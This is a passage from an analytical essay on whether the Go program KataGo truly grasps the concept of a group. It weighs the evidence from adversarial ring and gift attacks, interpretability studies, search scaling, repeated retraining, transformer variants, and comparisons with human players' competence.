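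The essay's author doubted that this explanation was complete, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his explanation. He argued that because KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, the ring must cause the failure.

The toy example brings out another difficulty with the miscounting explanation. KataGo's input already marks groups with up to three liberties, so a miscount could mislead it only about larger numbers, for example by turning eight liberties into sixteen. But in many of the lost games KataGo stays confident until one move before the capture, when its input has already marked the ring as short of liberties for some moves. A wrong liberty total doesn't easily explain that confidence.

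A possible answer from Wu's later comments is that the network may also be counting eyes more than once. This would do more damage than overcounting liberties. Groups with two or more eyes live in practically every training game, whatever surrounds them, so if a ring has one eye and the message goes round twice, the network should treat the group as certainly safe. A high liberty count gives no such guarantee, since a group with many liberties and no eyes still dies if all its neighbours are safe. Wu wrote this in comments on Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), a study of Leela Zero, and said that in all his tests of the programs' outputs the misjudgement was the same for eyes as for liberties.

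He also doubts that a strong network counts literal liberties. Expert players care about what he calls fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connecting move. Capturing the group then takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties. A network that tracks this vaguer quantity isn't wrong when it departs from the literal count, and researchers may not find a clean liberty counter inside it.

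This remains a hypothesis. Wu was over 70% confident that it is roughly what happens, but said in the same discussion that he had no explicit evidence or confirmation. One later experiment bears on part of it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained two ten-block networks on a million games by strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other used attention in three of its blocks, which lets every point draw on every other point in a single step. The network with attention had a lower error in recognising ring patterns (1.07, against 2.58 for the convolutional network). It also had a lower "attack probability", as the paper calls it, on 24 games from Wang and colleagues' adversary (23.91%, against 70.44%).

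The mixed network was also the better player, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because far stronger convolutional networks lose to rings. The result supports Wu's idea that the distance information has to travel matters. It doesn't show that any network counts by going round the ring repeatedly, and the attack still worked about a quarter of the time. Tseng and colleagues' program, which uses attention throughout, also loses to rings, so passing information from neighbour to neighbour can't be the only cause.

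A direct test would copy the network's activations at M4 and K15 from the open-ring board into the run on the closed-ring board and check whether this corrects the evaluation. One could also look for a channel whose value grows with each lap. Du thought it "likely not that hard" to get a rough idea of why the attack works, though she also mentioned that researchers at Redwood Research had looked into a liberty-counting problem and not got very far.

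### What search corrects

KataGo loses less often to the adversary when it searches more, as we would expect if it had a sound concept of a group and only made mistakes in applying it. But it could also lose less often because more search leads it to build fewer rings, without judging them any better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one. To rule this out, they fixed the position and varied only the amount of search, using the ten last-chance positions that Pelrine had picked from lost games and six traps in which the losing move came three moves before the capture.

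| Visits | Winning move found, ten last-chance positions | Winning move found, six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The table counts only moves that win outright, and in a few cases KataGo chose a move that left the outcome undecided. Only one three-move trap was still unsolved at 500,000 visits. KataGo failed it again at a million visits but found the right move at 2.5 million. It did not solve any of the five positions described in the previous section, even with a billion visits.

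Amateurs routinely read three moves ahead, so it is surprising that a program that examines 100,000 positions fails to do so in four cases out of six. This is probably because the network guides the search, and a network that rates KataGo's position at 99% whatever it plays does not steer the search towards the lines in which the ring dies. Even when the search finds the capture, the result applies to only one line of play. Wu has described the same limit with ladders, a capturing pattern covered below. The search can solve a ladder in one variation but must solve it again in each of the dozens or hundreds of others.

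More time helps KataGo differently from how it helps a player who has miscounted. The player recounts, finds the error, and then judges the group correctly in every variation. KataGo searches until it reaches positions where the ring has been captured, but its network still misjudges all the earlier positions as badly as before. This supports the view that KataGo has a substitute for the concept of a group. It is also a reason not to credit the concept to the network and search combined, at least at any search budget used in practice.

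### Ladders, liberty counts and hand-coded help

Before rings, Go networks got another elementary thing wrong: the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns. The defender has one move that might save a group in atari, the attacker has one move that puts it back in atari, and the same shape repeats diagonally across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, the attacker captures everything. If it runs into one of the defender's own stones, which Go players call a ladder breaker, the group escapes and the attacker's position usually falls apart. The sequence has almost no branches, but it can last dozens of moves and depend on a single stone in the opposite corner.

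Strong programs misread ladders even with thousands of playouts per move, and sometimes failed to notice that they or the opponent could capture a very large group on the next move. Leela Zero, which gets no liberty counts as input, had this problem well into its development. In the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a player described a position in which Leela Zero estimated its chance of winning at up to 90% and, even with 10,000 playouts, missed the danger of filling its own liberty.

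Wu dealt with both weaknesses by hand. Ordinary code computes the liberty maps in KataGo's input, as well as a map of the stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. Wu also added a large collection of variations to the training for some very complicated openings. Missing a move in a long memorised opening doesn't show that the network lacks a concept. The liberty inputs matter more here because they give the network correct information about liberties, which are part of the concept of a group.

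KataGo receives liberty information as input, but it can still miss what follows from a correct count. At around 220 million of its 545 million training steps, before the ring strategy took over, Wang and colleagues' adversary was already using a different method to beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into forming one large group with few liberties, often not a ring, and surrounded it with stones that KataGo could capture on the next move. Often KataGo then filled one of the group's last two liberties to connect two groups, and the adversary captured everything. This is the best evidence that KataGo lacks the concept of a group, since the method doesn't depend on a ring. But it is weak evidence against the program as people use it, because the method almost never won when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

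Wu found that the ladder input stopped the program from misreading common ladders but made it worse at rare positions where the right plan is to chase stones across the board even though the ladder fails, as in a well-known game of Lee Sedol's. A program that already has the ladder's result spends less search on playing it out. Wu accepted this drawback because ordinary ladders are at least a hundred times as common.

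Du tested what a network can work out about ladders unaided. She chose Leela Zero because its input contains only the stones of the last eight positions and whose turn it is. She built 50 pairs of boards showing the start of a ladder, with a breaker on only one board in each pair. The policy network gave the attacker's next ladder move an average probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it (both averaged on a logarithmic scale). So Leela Zero can read simple ladders without search.

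She then used a method called activation patching to find where the network does this. The network runs on the board without a breaker, but the experimenter overwrites a few of its activations with those from the board that has one. If the ladder move's probability then drops as though the breaker were there, those activations carry the information. The network has 40 layers of 256 channels, but overwriting only channel 118 in the first five layers, a total of 1,805 numbers, produced 79.9% of the full effect. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Information in Leela Zero can travel at most two points per layer in any direction, and the judgement forms about as early as that limit allows.

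This is stronger evidence than the ring analysis, because Du changed the activations and saw the output change, while Wang and colleagues only compared activations. What Du found still falls short of a beginner's concept of a ladder. The boards were artificial and simple, and Du examined only one of the four diagonal directions in which a ladder can run. Leela Zero has separate machinery for each direction, whereas a human who has learned the ladder can recognise it in all four. Recognition in real games may also be much worse. On positions from human games, Ju and colleagues' purely convolutional network judged ladders correctly 59.15% of the time, against 80.01% for the one with attention.

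Other work shows that Go networks carry information that matches human terms. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 games with written comments and trained simple linear classifiers to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position mentioned a term such as "atari". The classifiers had some success with two policy networks, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement. Wu found that a small network trained only to predict human moves had developed a channel that a Go player would recognise as a map of territory, although its training included no information about who won. Such findings make it implausible that KataGo has nothing resembling a human concept. But a classifier can pick up information that the network never uses, so these results can't show that KataGo draws the right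 consequences from a concept.

Wang and colleagues also constructed a position that probably shows a different kind of failure. Black has several groups in columns with gaps between them, and White has a large group on the right. Black should immediately connect across any gap White plays into, and otherwise connect any open gap. This joins Black's groups around the white group, which Black then captures to win. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the plan is easy to state but allows no mistakes over a long stretch. For a made-up example, if Black needed ten correct replies and had a 5% chance of missing each, it would go wrong in $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of games. A small chance of error on each move could therefore produce this loss rate, whereas on a ring KataGo is wrong about the same group for dozens of moves in a row.

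### A faulty concept or a different one?

If the evidence favours a substitute, we still have to decide whether a substitute this good is a flawed version of the concept of a group or a different concept. Commenters on the essay debated this in connection with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some concepts are so natural that any capable learner will arrive at them. One argued that KataGo had learned a concept very close to, but distinct from, that of a liberty, and that this seriously undermined the hypothesis because the rules of Go are so simple. Another thought KataGo had almost learned the real concept and lacked only robustness. Wu replied that there are two simple candidates, the set of empty points next to a group and a running total passed from stone to stone, and that normal games contain so little to distinguish them that a slight difference in ease of learning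 decides which one a network acquires.

The dispute is partly about words, but the answer also depends on what it means to have a concept. On Wu's account, KataGo correctly identifies which stones belong together. The count goes wrong because the network follows the connections between stones all the way round, which it could hardly do if it couldn't tell which stones were connected. It also draws the right conclusions about almost every shape, including most that it has never seen. It fails on one family of shapes, in the same direction each time and with great confidence. A person who counted like that and could not be talked out of it would have a defective idea of when a group is safe, but few Go teachers would say that the person had no idea what a group is.

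The second premise of the argument from the exploits is that a player with the concept of a group would not lose these groups. This holds up fairly well if the concept includes judging the safety of groups of any shape, since the losses don't look like slips. But KataGo then "lacks the concept of a group" only in this demanding sense. The next step, that nobody who lacks the concept understands Go, must then hold even for a player whose concept is sound for nearly every group except a ring.

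## Does the failure disappear with further training?

Large rings in danger of capture almost never came up in KataGo's self-play games, so its misjudgement could be due to inexperience. A person who had never seen such a ring might also misjudge the first one. KataGo's play after training on many rings is better evidence about its understanding.

Suppose a teacher shows a student twenty positions in which a square ring is about to die, and the student learns to save it every time. The student may have realised that a ring runs out of liberties like any other group, or may have memorised what to do about square rings. The teacher can test this with an oblong ring, or with a different group inside the ring. The student will solve the new problem if they have the idea, but probably not if they memorised the examples. Machine-learning researchers call success on new cases generalisation, and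 having the concept of a group requires it.

Training a new adversary is a harsher test than the teacher's new problem, because the adversary keeps searching until it finds something the program gets wrong. A program that handled 99 of 100 kinds of ring would still lose regularly to an adversary that had found the hundredth. So a new adversary's wins show that the program hasn't mastered every kind of ring, but not how many kinds it has mastered.

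### KataGo's own retraining

In December 2022 Wu began using hand-written positions based on the original ring attack as starting points for some of KataGo's self-play games. According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of the games started this way, which is close to Wu's upper estimate of how often dangerous large rings arise unprompted. Online players then found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added those, the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

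The retrained networks stopped losing to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, against a KataGo network from May 2023 that had received five months of ring training. After another 1,155 processor-days, the adversary won 47% of its games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, April 2025) repeated the test on two later networks. The first dates from December 2023 and had 3.3 times as much ring training as the May network. The adversary, trained for a further 1,098 processor-days, beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The new attack was narrower than the original, with almost the same arrangement of stones inside the ring in every game. The researchers suspect that retraining had closed off most of the other ways to win.

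Pelrine learned this attack too, but it took him more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits. In the winning game, which FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes, his last threat against the ring also threatened to cut off and capture a string of stones attached to it. KataGo gave up the string. It still had one chance to save the ring by capturing some of the stones inside, but it played elsewhere. Pelrine's team thinks the trick was to make the decisive move look as though it had another purpose.

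In February 2024 Wu added positions from the new adversaries to KataGo's training. By May 2024 the narrow attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 network. After only 293 processor-days, the adversary made bigger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

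The large-ring adversary had not trained against the December 2023 network, but beat it in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against that network won 27%. So the December network was already weak to large rings, and the positions that Wu added in February did not remove the weakness. Pelrine also found large rings much easier to use, and beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third try.

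KataGo evidently learned to handle the rings it trained on. It also learned something about similar rings, because the original adversary's rings varied from game to game and KataGo stopped losing to them. But what it learned did not extend to a ring of a different size, which a student who understood the idea would have handled.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the original adversary saved before it had discovered the ring attack. The new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits without using rings, by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

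The attack relies on "superko", a rule in most rule sets that stops games from repeating forever by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Say KataGo is White and has one stone inside the area of a black group that is dead because it has only one eye. White adds a second stone next to the first, and Black captures both with a single move. White could normally capture the stone that did this, but superko forbids it because the board would return to its position before White added the second stone. Black then plays there again and makes a second eye, so the group lives.

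In a sample game on *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and kept doing so. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so another such offer there would revive the whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344 and a similar one on the left side at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

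The gift is hard to explain, because KataGo trained under superko rules and its input marks the moves they forbid. Even without those rules, White would gain nothing by giving up two stones to get one back. Wu's hypothesis that the network counts liberties repeatedly around a loop doesn't cover this case, so KataGo has at least one weakness unrelated to rings.

But search corrects this error much more easily than it corrects the ring error. The gift adversary's win rate falls sharply above about 1,024 visits, because KataGo only has to look a small, fixed number of moves ahead to see the damage, whereas a ring attacker can make the trap longer. Pelrine carried out the gift attack only against KataGo without search, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo didn't offer the gift. Retraining also worked, at least against this adversary, which won none of 200 games against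 the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The gift error therefore looks more like an oversight that more search can correct than a missing concept.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to keep KataGo strong at ordinary Go, so he gave ring positions only a small share of its training. Tseng and colleagues gave games against an adversary a much larger share. They took the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten and trained it against that adversary until its win rate levelled off. Then they froze the new network and trained the adversary against it. They did this nine times. During the defence phases, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary, over 200 times the share that ring positions had at first in the official training run. The rest were self-play, to preserve its general strength.

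In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it still beat the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, although its opponent was terrible at ordinary Go, and it kept losing when it used very little search. The final adversary then beat the final network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine adversaries captured rings, and they differed mainly in the group inside. The first adversary kept a small living group there and got KataGo to form a ring with an eye. The second made the inner group very large. The next few made it small again and got KataGo to cut it off from the adversary's own territory. The seventh and eighth built kos into the inner group, which are shapes where the two sides can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth used a small diamond with a square ring around it.

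Tseng and colleagues say that a human who could beat one version of the attack could almost certainly beat them all. A player who counts liberties does so the same way whether the inner group is a square or a diamond. KataGo had to relearn its defence for each version, which is good evidence that it was learning particular kinds of ring rather than the general rule.

The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate networks. One started from the same early version as the gift adversary. It leaves many of its own stones in atari and lures KataGo into forming a long ring that includes "bamboo joints". A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by a one-point gap. It is normally a secure connection because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split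 a joint. KataGo connects the joint, which leaves the ring with only one liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved it by capturing one of the stones in atari. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits and was trained with 5% of the computing power used for the defended network.

The other new adversary, which passes for its first few moves and then builds a ring, won 91% of its games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the two adversaries won only 4% and 5%. Like the gift adversary, they still won between 13% and 29% of games with no search of their own, so their wins at 512 visits don't come from searching more than KataGo.

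The nine rounds also weakened KataGo somewhat. At 4,096 visits, the final network is about 107 Elo points weaker than the one the researchers started with, and it lost 66% of its games against that network. The final network is still far stronger than any human.

### Replacing the convolutions

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use attention in every layer, so they should avoid the problem if Wu is right that the liberty count goes wrong because convolutional layers pass information only between neighbours.

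Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images, entirely on games it played against itself. They rate it at 3,863 Elo with 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record, and at 3,974 with 65,536. They also hired two professionals to play it, and the games are in FAR AI's *Vision transformer*. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan. It lost the first game against Li in a notoriously complicated corner opening that early versions of KataGo also misplayed, and Li agreed to avoid that opening in the second.

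The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After another 409 processor-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, where the researchers estimate the transformer is superhuman. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, and this was the easiest of the paper's attacks for him to carry out.

The researchers also built two positions for the transformer on an 11 by 11 board, one with a closed ring and one with a single stone swapped to break the ring. Black is winning in both. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance on average over ten trials when the ring was closed, but 1.7% when it was broken. With 2,048 visits, it got the closed ring right too, giving White 6.5%. So the closed ring alone can flip the evaluation, even in a network that doesn't depend on passing information from neighbour to neighbour.

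The transformer may fail because its 16 layers are too few to work out the state of a large ring. If so, it should do better on small boards, where rings are smaller. But it lost heavily to its adversary on boards as small as 13 by 13, and the misjudged position above is smaller still. This makes lack of depth a less likely explanation, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

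Ju and colleagues' hybrid network, ResTNet, lost to the original adversary only about a quarter of the time, but this is hard to compare with Tseng and colleagues' result because each game started with a ring already on the board and the team didn't train a new adversary against the hybrid. After its first retraining, KataGo did better against the original adversary than the hybrid did, but it lost 47% of games once the adversary had adapted. The hybrid's loss rate therefore probably underestimates how often a determined attacker would win.

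The table gives Tseng and colleagues' main results. The computing column shows the computing used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of that used to train the network it attacks. The original adversary's share is 10% here, not the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's training took more computing. The transformer's figures are above 100% because it took so little computing to train.

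| Network attacked | Its visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's computing (% of network's) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | Original | 10 | 97% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | 10,000,000 | Original | 10 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Original, trained further | 13 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Narrow ring | 13 | 65% |
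| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Narrow ring | 13 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Large ring | 9 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Large ring | 9 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ninth-round | 26 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth-round | 26 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Bamboo joint | 5 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Passing start | 9 | 91% |
| Transformer | 512 | Original | 393 | 2.5% |
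| Transformer | 65,536 | Original, trained further | 467 | 78% |

### Self-play, or deep learning in general?

If convolutions aren't the cause, self-play training might be. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Board*, suggest that self-play may reinforce predictable patterns that an adversary can exploit. The same network plays both sides, so both sides misjudge the same positions. If it evaluates a dying ring as safe, it neither attacks the ring as one player nor defends it as the other. The ring survives, and training on the game's result reinforces the evaluation that such rings are safe.

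Tests by Tseng and colleagues fit this account. They saved versions of the transformer, and of a small convolutional network trained the same way, at points during training and played the adversaries against each version. Both networks became vulnerable early and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger at ordinary Go. More self-play alone did not remove the vulnerability. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more resistant.

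Ju and colleagues' purely convolutional network learned only from human games, and the adversary still beat it 70% of the time, which suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the failure. That network is much weaker than KataGo, though, and might have lost some of those games for ordinary reasons. Human players rarely form large rings either, so a network would learn little about them from either kind of training data.

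Another possibility is that the weakness belongs to deep learning in general. Image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. Tseng and colleagues think the shared cause is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more broadly, but their experiments can't separate the two because every program they attacked was a deep network trained through self-play. They suggest trying methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or that aim directly for an unexploitable strategy, as DeepNash did for the board game Stratego. If a program trained in one of these ways still lost to rings, self-play would seem less likely to be the cause.

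### Would more training close the gap?

There is a reasonable case that further training would remove the failure, because defending against a known attack takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's training took 282 processor-days and the adversary's took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues infer that a program might become fully robust by training against a large enough collection of attacks, and that the bottleneck is finding them. Their nine rounds added only about 2% to the network's previous training steps.

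KataGo also seems to learn new rings faster than it used to. After December 2022, it needed several hundred million training steps to sharply reduce the original adversary's win rate. The narrow ring's win rate dropped much sooner after Wu added its positions in February 2024. This is what we would expect if some of the earlier learning carried over.

The retrained networks are harder to beat when they search deeply. The 2022 network lost 72% of games even at ten million visits, while the later ones lost between 27% and 56% at 65,536. When Tseng and colleagues attacked the nine-round network with the bamboo-joint adversary, its progress stalled at a win rate of 4% against 4,096 visits after 1,401 processor-days. This doesn't prove that the network is safe, because the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked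 at high visit counts. The ninth-round adversary also beat the same network at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against 512 visits or fewer.

The computation needed to attack KataGo's official networks hasn't risen steadily. Adversaries needed 1,155 processor-days of further training to attack the May 2023 network, 1,098 for the December 2023 network and 293 for the May 2024 network. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the training schedules differed and each adversary stopped training at a different win rate. They are also upper limits, since a better method might find a winning attack with less computation.

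More search doesn't make up for the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues measured how much search each network needs to beat a copy of itself limited to a fixed number of visits, and how much it needs to beat the adversaries. The networks need more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their copies, but extra search helps much sooner against the bamboo-joint and gift adversaries.

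If KataGo became reliable on every kind of ring after training on millions of them, it would be wrong to say it lacked the concept just because a human beginner needs only a few examples. Having a concept doesn't depend on how long it took to learn. The experiments show that KataGo learns about rings slowly and piecemeal, and that it was not yet reliable on every kind by May 2024, but they don't show that it can't become reliable.

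### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues' May 2024 target was the latest and strongest network of its size when they chose it. KataGo began releasing larger, stronger networks that same month, but the team did not attack them because that would have required reworking its software.

Development has continued since. According to its release notes, KataGo 1.16.0, from spring 2025, added a new way of generating training data. The notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list mainly bug fixes and include a request for volunteers to keep contributing to the training run. By August 2026 the program had reached version 1.18.1.

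The biggest change is that KataGo now has its own transformer networks. In a customer notice, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei claims that the new network gives much stronger analysis with the same number of playouts at about the same speed, and misreads complicated fights less often. This is a vendor's claim, and it does not cover rings. If it is right, KataGo's transformers have overcome a shortcoming of Tseng and colleagues' version, which was weaker than a convolutional network with the same computing budget.

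No one appears to have published a new adversary trained against a KataGo network from after May 2024. Every official network from 2023 and 2024 that researchers attacked lost to a new adversary, even though Wu had trained it against the old ones. This is a reason to expect that the current networks would lose too. But the networks that lost were convolutional and had at most 17 months of ring training, and a strong transformer with several years of it might not lose.

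## Is it fair to compare the program with human players?

The exploits count against KataGo's understanding only if human understanding does not fail in the same way. Professionals regularly lose to KataGo, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept of a group. A loss proves little by itself, so critics have to show that KataGo reliably gets wrong something that ordinary players get right.

### Human-robustness

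Tseng and colleagues turn this claim into a definition. A program is "human-robust" against a set of opponents if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its decisions and consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. An imaginary observer who knows everything about the game picks when the person takes over, but the person has to choose moves without hindsight.

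In the game that Pelrine annotated, for example, the observer would have an amateur take over for Black at the last chance to save the ring. If the amateur saves it and KataGo then plays the rest of the game, Black wins by a huge margin. KataGo is therefore not human-robust, even though the amateur would lose any full game against it.

The definition takes the phrase "ordinary skill" from patent law, where it describes someone who has normal knowledge of a field and is not a genius. Naming a different group, such as professionals, would set a different standard. The definition includes an observer because a person who had to choose the moments would need to foresee the program's mistakes or outplay it throughout. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses. "Substantially better" means winning instead of losing, though a stricter version could count any gain of more than about five points.

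The word "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. Some beginners rush to capture stones already dead. This wastes moves, but it can also remove stones an adversary would have used later. When those beginners improve, they stop making these captures and lose the protection.

Tseng and colleagues say that none of the programs they tested meets even the weakest version of this standard, because an amateur can defend against the attacks "virtually 100% of the time". They reason that each defence is simple. Depending on the attack, the player has to capture the stones inside the ring first, refuse the gift, or avoid filling their own last liberty.

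### What amateurs have actually done

The "virtually 100%" figure is a judgement, not a measurement. Neither research team reports giving amateurs the critical positions and counting how many they solved. They did measure how well the adversaries play against people.

Tony Wang, the first author of the original paper and a novice at Go, beat the ring adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White, according to FAR AI. He also beat the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. Wang and colleagues then put the ring adversary on the KGS server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a complete beginner to 1, just below the dan ranks, so 17 kyu is a novice level.

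These results confirm that the adversary is a weak player, but they provide much less evidence about whether amateurs can save rings. A novice might have won without forming a ring, or might have captured the stones inside one out of the beginner's habit that the definition excludes.

The adversary also chose its moves by predicting what KataGo would play without search, even when its opponent was a person. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped it win many more games, because it also does badly against versions of KataGo that it wasn't trained to beat. That is reasonable, but if these attacks are so specific to their targets, the failure of one trained on KataGo is weak evidence of how well an attack trained on people would do.

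The claim that amateurs would see the danger depends on the judgement of Pelrine, the team's Go expert. I mostly trust that judgement here, since anyone who knows the rules can check the liberty counts, but "virtually 100%" is probably too high for weak amateurs, who regularly miscount capturing races.

Researchers could easily test this by showing players of various ranks the ten last-chance positions in which KataGo never found the winning move with 1,600 visits. They would need to mix in ordinary positions, because showing someone only critical positions hints that there is something to find. Go problems are easier than games partly because they give this hint, and the all-knowing observer in Tseng and colleagues' definition gives the same help.

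### The frozen professional

The more serious objection is that KataGo faced a test that no person has ever faced. The copy under attack was frozen, and the adversary could play about a million games against it and query its network at will. Wang and colleagues chose this set-up because it matches how people use downloaded copies of such programs. That makes it a realistic test of the program's security, but not a fair comparison with people.

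Suppose someone could train against a professional the way the adversary trained against KataGo. He makes exact copies of her and plays each game against a new copy, which remembers none of the earlier games. He can show a copy any position and learn how likely she is to play each move. He starts with copies of her as a child, just as the adversary started with early KataGo networks, then moves on to adult copies who must play instantly, and finally to copies with more and more time to think. A million two-hour games would take one player about 228 years without a break, but the copies can play at the same time.

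The attacker would certainly win some games against copies of a human professional. If identical copies in identical circumstances always played the same moves, he would need only one win, because he could replay that game and win every time. Even professionals occasionally overlook that a group is in atari, usually when they are short of time. A copy reset to the moment before such a mistake would make it again, and an amateur who took over at that moment would do better. Under a literal reading of the definition, the professional would not be human-robust either.

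So a high win rate against a frozen opponent is weak evidence of a missing concept. But the ring attack does more than replay one game. It works even though KataGo's moves vary between games, a person can carry it out by hand, and it sometimes beats programs that the adversary never trained against. To have a comparable weakness, the professional would have to misjudge one kind of position almost every time, and it would have to be a kind that other professionals also misjudge and ordinary amateurs handle correctly.

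The attacker would also have to be someone whom amateurs can beat. Otherwise, KataGo itself would count as a successful attack on every professional. Exploitability therefore can't answer the question, because it measures only how well the best possible opponent would do, and any human player's exploitability is already close to the maximum.

Nobody knows whether the attack would find such a weakness in a human player. Ford and colleagues give one theoretical reason to expect that it would. They argue that any classifier, human or machine, that handles ordinary variation imperfectly will also have inputs that fool it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) discuss this argument in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

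Resetting a professional's memory between games might not make her as easy to exploit as the program, because she could still think during each game. If she saw a strange ring of stones, she could ignore her intuition and count its liberties one by one, which works for any shape. The attacker would need positions in which she doesn't think to count, or positions in which counting isn't enough, which would probably be long, complicated fights that amateurs also get wrong.

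It is also unclear what an equal test would be. The adversary's million games were under 2% of the number that KataGo played in training. Letting an attacker play a million games against a professional would be harsh on her. But if she has played 20,000 games in her life, 2% of that is 400, and an attacker that starts from random moves would learn almost nothing in so few, so matching the proportion would make her nearly impossible to attack.

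### Performance and competence

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare adults with infants or animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" makes a performance error, because they still know the past tense of "swim", while one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence.

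To find out whether a failure shows a lack of competence, researchers remove the obstacle that might be hiding it. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers show babies objects that appear to float without support, the babies stare for longer, as if surprised, so they seem to know that unsupported things fall.

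Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it is safer to conclude that he lacked the competence.

Firestone suggests putting humanlike constraints on machines, putting machinelike constraints on people, and adapting the task to each. He writes mainly about image recognition, but the suggestions carry over to Go. The frozen professional is an extreme case of a machinelike constraint. A practical one would be to give players about a second to judge each ring position, so they have to rely on intuition, as KataGo does without search. I suspect many good players would then misjudge some rings, and the gap between them and KataGo's bare network would shrink.

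Adapting the task to the program would prevent the passing trick, which depended on a mismatch over scoring, but not the ring attack, because a captured ring comes off the board under any rules. Another possible mismatch is that a program trained mainly to win may play weaker moves when it is far ahead. That would explain bad moves but not a wrong estimate of the position, and KataGo still puts its chance of winning at 99% while the ring is being captured.

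The obvious obstacle left to remove is limited search, which is a bit like playing under time pressure. More search helps in many positions, but KataGo still got five wrong with a billion visits, about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. By Firestone's reasoning, this looks more like Nim's failure than the infants'.

Extra search doesn't let KataGo switch to another method, as a person with more time can, so the parallel isn't exact. KataGo may still have some competence with rings that search doesn't bring out. But its retraining was slow and piecemeal, which makes this less likely, since a program that already had the competence should have needed only a few examples.

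### Human blind spots

A fair comparison also needs a realistic picture of human players. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. In Go, that would mean comparing KataGo with an imaginary amateur who never miscounts.

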